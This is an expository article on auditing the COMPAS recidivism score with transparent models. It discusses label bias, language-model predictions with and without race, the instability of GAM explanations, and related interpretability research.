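This is some reason to take their race finding more seriously. If police miss more white reoffenders than Black ones, the records understate white defendants' risk. That label bias would make the audit understate how much worse COMPAS treats Black defendants than white ones.

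Fogliato and colleagues examined how sensitive other fairness results for COMPAS are to unrecorded crime. The company defends COMPAS by saying that a given score means the same risk for both races. The researchers calculated how many white defendants would have to have reoffended without being caught for a standard statistical test to reject that claim. It would take 20 if all of them had a score of 8, or 30 if at most about a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score had escaped arrest. These are worst cases, chosen to overturn the result with as few people as possible, and nobody knows how many hidden reoffenders there are or what scores they received. But the company's evidence of equal treatment is fragile if risk means the chance of committing another crime rather than the chance of being arrested for one.

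They also considered what would happen if white defendants really reoffended as often as Black defendants and police had missed the difference. For most ways of distributing the reoffenders police missed across the scores, the racial gaps in error rates grew rather than disappeared.

Designers of risk scores can predict arrests for violent crimes instead of all arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes data on violent-crime arrests as more meaningful but less plentiful. Auditors could likewise train the outcome model only on violent rearrests. This would probably reduce label bias, but with fewer cases the curves would be less certain, especially for small groups.

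### Withholding race from language models

Tan later took part in a study that asked language models to make the same kind of prediction, running every experiment both with and without the defendant's race. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2025 with Tan as last author) used 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo each person's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Newer models have replaced all three, which date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current systems.

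Stating race usually made the predictions more accurate, but the effect varied by model and group. GPT-4o became more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black defendants, Llama became more accurate for Black defendants, and Mistral NeMo became less accurate for Hispanic defendants. Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found that including race made no significant difference to a Claude model's accuracy. Mallari and colleagues concluded that race matters more than that result suggested.

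The study is only a partial test of the argument against deleting race. The researchers removed race from the prompt, not from the models' training data, and they didn't train the models on arrest records as a company would to build a risk score. But the study does show that withholding race has no single predictable effect.

They also tried leaving protected features in the prompt and telling the models it was illegal to consider them. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama predicted far fewer reoffenders, and its accuracy fell for almost every group and setup. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black ones. The models also refused to answer more often, and high refusal rates were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants. The instruction covered age as well as race, and age is one of the best predictors of rearrest, so some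 of the lost accuracy may have come from ignoring it.

Accuracy in this study means correctly predicting rearrest, so it is open to the same label bias as the COMPAS audits. Mallari and colleagues therefore also measured agreement, the share of defendants for whom two decision-makers give the same answer, which requires no outcome labels. They compared the models with COMPAS and with the majority vote of 20 lay people from an earlier study. The models agreed with the lay people on 83 to 87 percent of defendants, but with COMPAS on 60 to 67 percent.

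Part of the difference probably arises because the lay people and the models had the same short description, while COMPAS used answers to its questionnaire. Agreement between a model and lay people also can't show that a decision is fair, since both may have the same bias.

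## What interpretability adds, and when a transparent model misleads

In her 2018 statement of dissertation plans, Tan argued that transparent models have an advantage in auditing because the auditor doesn't have to know in advance which biases to look for. Comparing error rates by race, for example, only tests for a bias the auditor already suspects. A transparent model has a curve for every feature, and an odd curve can point to a problem that nobody had thought to test.

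### Finding biases nobody suspected

Most earlier methods tested a feature chosen in advance. In the Distill-and-Compare paper, Tan and colleagues described how auditors removed, shuffled or obscured a protected feature and measured how much the predictions changed. Such a test gives no information about other features. New York City's hiring rule has the same limit, because an audit that covers only race and sex could miss a penalty for age.

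Tan's main example is age in COMPAS. The mimic and outcome models were very similar between ages 20 and 70 but disagreed below and above that range. The mimic model gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while the outcome model's risk appeared to be highest for the youngest people. Tan wrote that she and her colleagues had not suspected bias at these ages, and that they went back to the data to look for explanations after seeing the result.

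Tan and her coauthors found a possible explanation for the low scores at 18 and 19. When they let their model include pairs of features, very young age interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay in jail. If some young defendants are low risk and COMPAS can't represent such combinations, it may lower the score of everyone that young. But Rudin, Wang and Coker estimated the age effect in COMPAS by a different method and found that it was highest for the youngest defendants and fell with age. If they are right, the low scores don't come from how the formula treats age, and the missing questionnaire answers are a more likely cause.

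The mimic reverses the effect of sex, rating women too high and men too low. This finding is better supported than the age findings because women make up 19 percent of the data, or about 1,170 of 6,172 people. ProPublica's regression found an effect in the same direction, although it used records from the same county.

The youngest and oldest age groups are much smaller, with 3 percent of the people (about 185) between 18 and 20 and 0.5 percent (about 31) over 70. For the oldest group, the outcome model's confidence intervals were much wider than the mimic model's. Tan and colleagues suggested that the company may have deliberately kept its formula simple at such extreme ages.

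Tan's other example is a widely used dataset of German loans. She trained a transparent model on the outcomes and noticed that the error bars were much wider for native Germans than for foreigners. The dataset contained only a handful of native Germans, so she concluded that it probably came from a very specific population and was a poor basis for studying bias in lending. Swapped labels could also explain why a German loan dataset has almost no Germans. Either way, the wide error bars led her to a flaw in the data that could have made a comparison of Germans with foreigners unreliable.

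Inspecting every curve has a cost, because more comparisons produce more false alarms. If an auditor makes $k$ independent checks at the 95 percent level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^k$$

The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent for two protected features, 26 percent for six, and 68 percent for 22. The true rates should be somewhat lower for Distill-and-Compare because its intervals tend to be too wide. The usual remedy is to search for odd curves in one half of the data and confirm them in the other. That would work for women in the Broward file, but it would leave only about 15 people over 70 in each half.

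Someone also has to notice the odd curve. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) tested this with people who had studied machine learning or were doing PhDs in science and engineering. They gave 24 of them an explanation of a model that predicted bicycle rentals, either as a set of additive curves or as a decision tree. They said the data contained one error and asked where it might be. The curves showed low demand in spring and high demand in winter, the wrong way round. A third of the people with curves caught the error, compared with 8 percent of those with the tree.

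The groups were so small that the difference is probably four people against one. The result favors curves over trees, but two thirds of the people with curves missed an error they had been told to look for, and an auditor would not get that hint.

### Comparing COMPAS with human judgment

Transparent models can also show how two sets of judgments differ. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared COMPAS with the judgments of lay online workers, which Mallari and colleagues later used. For each defendant, Tan and colleagues turned the share of the 20 workers who predicted reoffending into a score out of ten, then trained iGAM models to imitate that score and the COMPAS score.

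The curves for age were similar, but the workers gave more weight than COMPAS did to prior arrests and the seriousness of the charge. A second group of workers was also told each defendant's race. Their scores were about 0.14 points higher than the first group's for Black defendants and 0.16 points lower for white defendants. Both shifts are small on a ten-point scale, and some of the difference may come from using different workers.

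The researchers hoped that combining the two scores would give better predictions. COMPAS and the workers were both right for 49 percent of defendants and both wrong for 19 percent. Only COMPAS was right for 16 percent, and only the workers were right for another 16 percent. Someone who could always tell which of the two to believe would be right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for either one alone.

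On the disputed cases, the best combination of COMPAS, the workers' score and the defendants' features predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.07; chance is 0.5. Without COMPAS, the AUC was 0.59. The defendants whose outcomes COMPAS predicted correctly looked much like those whose outcomes the workers predicted correctly, at least on the few features in the file.

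Tan and colleagues attributed the result partly to the small sample and the use of arrest records to measure crime. They also pointed out that the workers had no criminal justice experience, so judges with more information might do better. In this study, the transparent models showed why the two scores disagreed but did not help determine which one was right.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

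The strongest evidence against trusting a transparent model too easily comes from *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021, first posted in 2020), which Tan co-authored. Chang, Tan and colleagues trained nine kinds of GAM on ten data sets, five times each on different splits. One of the data sets was the Broward County file, where the models predicted reoffending, as the outcome model does in Distill-and-Compare.

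Six of the nine kinds of GAM had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745 on the Broward data, a spread far smaller than the variation between splits. But their curves were very different. The spline GAM, which is built from smooth curves, showed a strong effect of race, while another, EBM-BF, showed little or none. In the spline GAM, risk also rose steeply with length of stay in jail, while in a third model length of stay had no effect.

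The disagreement about race comes largely from how the algorithms divide credit among features. EBM, a tree-based GAM from the same family as iGAM, goes through the features in turn and fits each one to the remaining error. EBM-BF is a greedy version that always picks the feature that reduces the error most. If prior arrests are correlated with race and predict reoffending better, EBM-BF keeps choosing prior arrests, which leaves little for race to explain. EBM showed a much larger race effect than EBM-BF on the same data, with almost the same accuracy.

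An auditor who used EBM-BF could therefore conclude that race doesn't matter. Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread weight over more features, because people are more likely to notice a possible bias in them. They write that there is no easy way to judge which model is more correct about causes, and they don't claim that the larger race effect is the true one.

Models that use fewer features can also make worse predictions for small groups. In census income data, the greedy version's loss (a measure of prediction error) was about 5 percent higher than EBM's for white people and 19 percent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". In the Broward data, the loss rose by 6 percent for Asian defendants and by 0.5 percent overall, but the data include only 31 Asian defendants.

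In the paper, the researchers generally recommend tree-based GAMs. They ranked five algorithms on six properties and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. EBM scored 12.5 and XGB, another tree-based model, scored 13, compared with 22 for the spline GAM. One reason is that trees can capture sudden jumps. In intensive care records, EBM showed a sharp drop in the risk of death where a measure of blood oxygen equaled 332. That number was the average, which someone had filled in for patients whose oxygen had not been measured, and those patients were mostly healthier. The spline GAM smoothed over the drop and distorted the curve around it. This is the kind of discovery Tan described in 2018, and it depended on the choice of algorithm.

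Tree-based models can produce false jumps too. EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attributed to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a known, smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The explanation about doctors may be right, but the dips alone are weak evidence for it.

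The same kind of test weakens the case for EBM in particular. On a scale where 0 is the worst algorithm and 100 the best, EBM's average worst-case score for recovering the known curves was 38, against 52 for XGB and 54 for a GAM that favors flat curves with few jumps. EBM came first overall because the researchers gave all six properties equal weight. XGB looks like the better choice for an auditor who mainly wants accurate curves.

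Distill-and-Compare is partly protected from this problem because it uses the same algorithm for both models, so some of the distortion should cancel when their results are subtracted. The cancellation may be incomplete, because the mimic is trained on scores on a scale while the outcome model is trained on noisy yes-or-no outcomes. An algorithm that ignores weak features could drop race from one model and keep it in the other, creating a false gap. An auditor can check for this by repeating the comparison with several kinds of GAM and giving little weight to any gap that appears with only one.

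### Why there is no single additive explanation

Better algorithms can't remove all of the disagreement. In the paper with the bicycle study, Tan and colleagues explain that a model can have many additive explanations when its features are correlated or interact.

Take correlation first. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal for everyone, then for any number $c$

$$h_1(x_1)+h_2(x_2)\approx[h_1(x_1)+c\,x_1]+[h_2(x_2)-c\,x_2]$$

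The predictions barely change, but the curves can look completely different. Tan and colleagues showed a milder version with bicycle rental data that record both the temperature and how warm it feels. They doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained a neural network and explained it with additive curves. A bump appeared in the curve for temperature, as it should, but also in the curve for how warm it felt. They concluded that correlated features can't be analyzed separately. In criminal justice data, that applies to race and anything correlated with it.

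Interactions cause a different error. Suppose a score adds 4 points for people who are young and have a prior arrest, and nothing for anyone else. If the four combinations of age and record are equally common, the best additive model starts at −1 and adds 2 points for youth and 2 for a prior arrest.

| | Actual points | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Older, no prior arrest | 0 | −1 |
| Young, no prior arrest | 0 | 1 |
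| Older, prior arrest | 0 | 1 |
| Young, prior arrest | 4 | 3 |

The age curve makes the score appear to penalize all young people, although those without a record get no points. Adding a term for age and record together fixes the prediction. Terms of this kind reduced the explanation's typical error from 0.98 to 0.60 on the bicycle data but made almost no difference on a set of credit data. An algorithm can still move part of an effect between the pair term and the single-variable curves without changing any prediction.

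Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) made the point about correlation in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, using simulated data in which they knew the true causes. Replacing a feature that directly affected the outcome with one merely related to it raised the typical error only from 0.528 to 0.539. They urge restraint in calling such models interpretable and suggest giving experts several good models instead of one.

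Explaining a single person's score can be even less reliable. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, used a model that gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 percent chance of surviving the Titanic. One common method fixes a person's features one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. Traveling in second class lowers the boy's chances by 7 percentage points if the method fixes class before age, but raises them by 48 if it fixes age first. A defendant who asked how much a prior arrest had added to a score could get similarly contradictory answers.

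Giles Hooker, one of Tan's co-authors on Distill-and-Compare, later worked on another source of instability. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, pointed out that a mimic can change when someone trains it on a different sample, even if the black-box model stays the same. Their remedy is to keep generating new cases and asking the black-box model to score them until the same mimic would reliably win again. To separate the best candidate from one rival, the number of cases must exceed

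$$n' = \frac{2Z_\alpha^2\,\hat\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two candidates' average errors, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of that difference across cases, and $Z_\alpha$ depends on how much risk of a different result the auditor will accept. If $d$ is half as large, the auditor needs four times as many cases.

An auditor who has only records can't use this remedy, because it requires querying the model. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated it on decision trees, rule lists and formulas, but not on GAMs. The confidence intervals in Distill-and-Compare can show an auditor this instability but can't remove it.

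### Should courts use black-box scores at all?

Cynthia Rudin, the lead author of the COMPAS critique discussed earlier, raised a more basic objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that explanations of black-box models can be unreliable or misleading, and that people making important decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this view and mention research in which biased models produced explanations that showed no sign of bias.

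A mimic's curves only estimate someone else's formula. If a court used a GAM as its risk score, the curves would be the formula itself, and a defendant could add up the points. The disagreement that Chang and colleagues found would still make it hard to say what the data show about race, but there would be no doubt about how the court's score used race.

COMPAS could also probably be replaced by a simpler model with little loss of accuracy. Its AUC was 0.70 on the 1,000 defendants in the study of human judgment, while Chang and colleagues' best GAMs reached about 0.74 with six features. The comparison favors the GAMs, which were trained on Broward County's own outcomes and tested on a different sample. Still, it provides no evidence that secrecy or complexity improves predictions.

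But Rudin's advice is for whoever chooses the model, and an outside auditor doesn't choose it. ProPublica couldn't make Broward County replace COMPAS, but the people already scored still had a reason to want it examined. The two positions are compatible. A court choosing a new score should follow Rudin, while an auditor facing an existing secret one has to work with an imperfect explanation. Evidence from such audits may also help persuade an agency to switch to an interpretable model.

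### Finding errors with internal access

An auditor inside the company can resolve many of these ambiguities, because they know the inputs and can query the model as often as Zhou and colleagues' test requires. They can also trace a model's errors back to its training data. Wang, Adebayo, Tan and colleagues (2023) presented a method for doing this in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*.

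The method looks for groups of cases that a model gets wrong for the same reason. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how the error on a case $x$ would change if a training example $z$ had counted for slightly more:

$$\text{influence}(z,x)\approx-\nabla L(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the error on one case changes as the model's internal numbers change, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error. The method gives each case a list of numbers that summarizes how the training data influence it, then groups cases with similar lists. The auditor looks for groups with many errors and examines the training examples that influenced them most. For example, if a risk score often failed for teenagers, the auditor might trace the errors to a few unusual teenagers in the training data.

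Like the approach Tan described in 2018, this doesn't require anyone to choose a protected feature in advance, but it does need the model's internals and training data, which ProPublica and Tan's team never had for COMPAS. It also measures errors against the recorded outcomes, so it can't reveal label bias that the model has learned to reproduce.

Tan has worked at Facebook and Salesforce but has said very little in public about how either company audits its models. The 2023 paper presents a research method and does not describe either company's practice.
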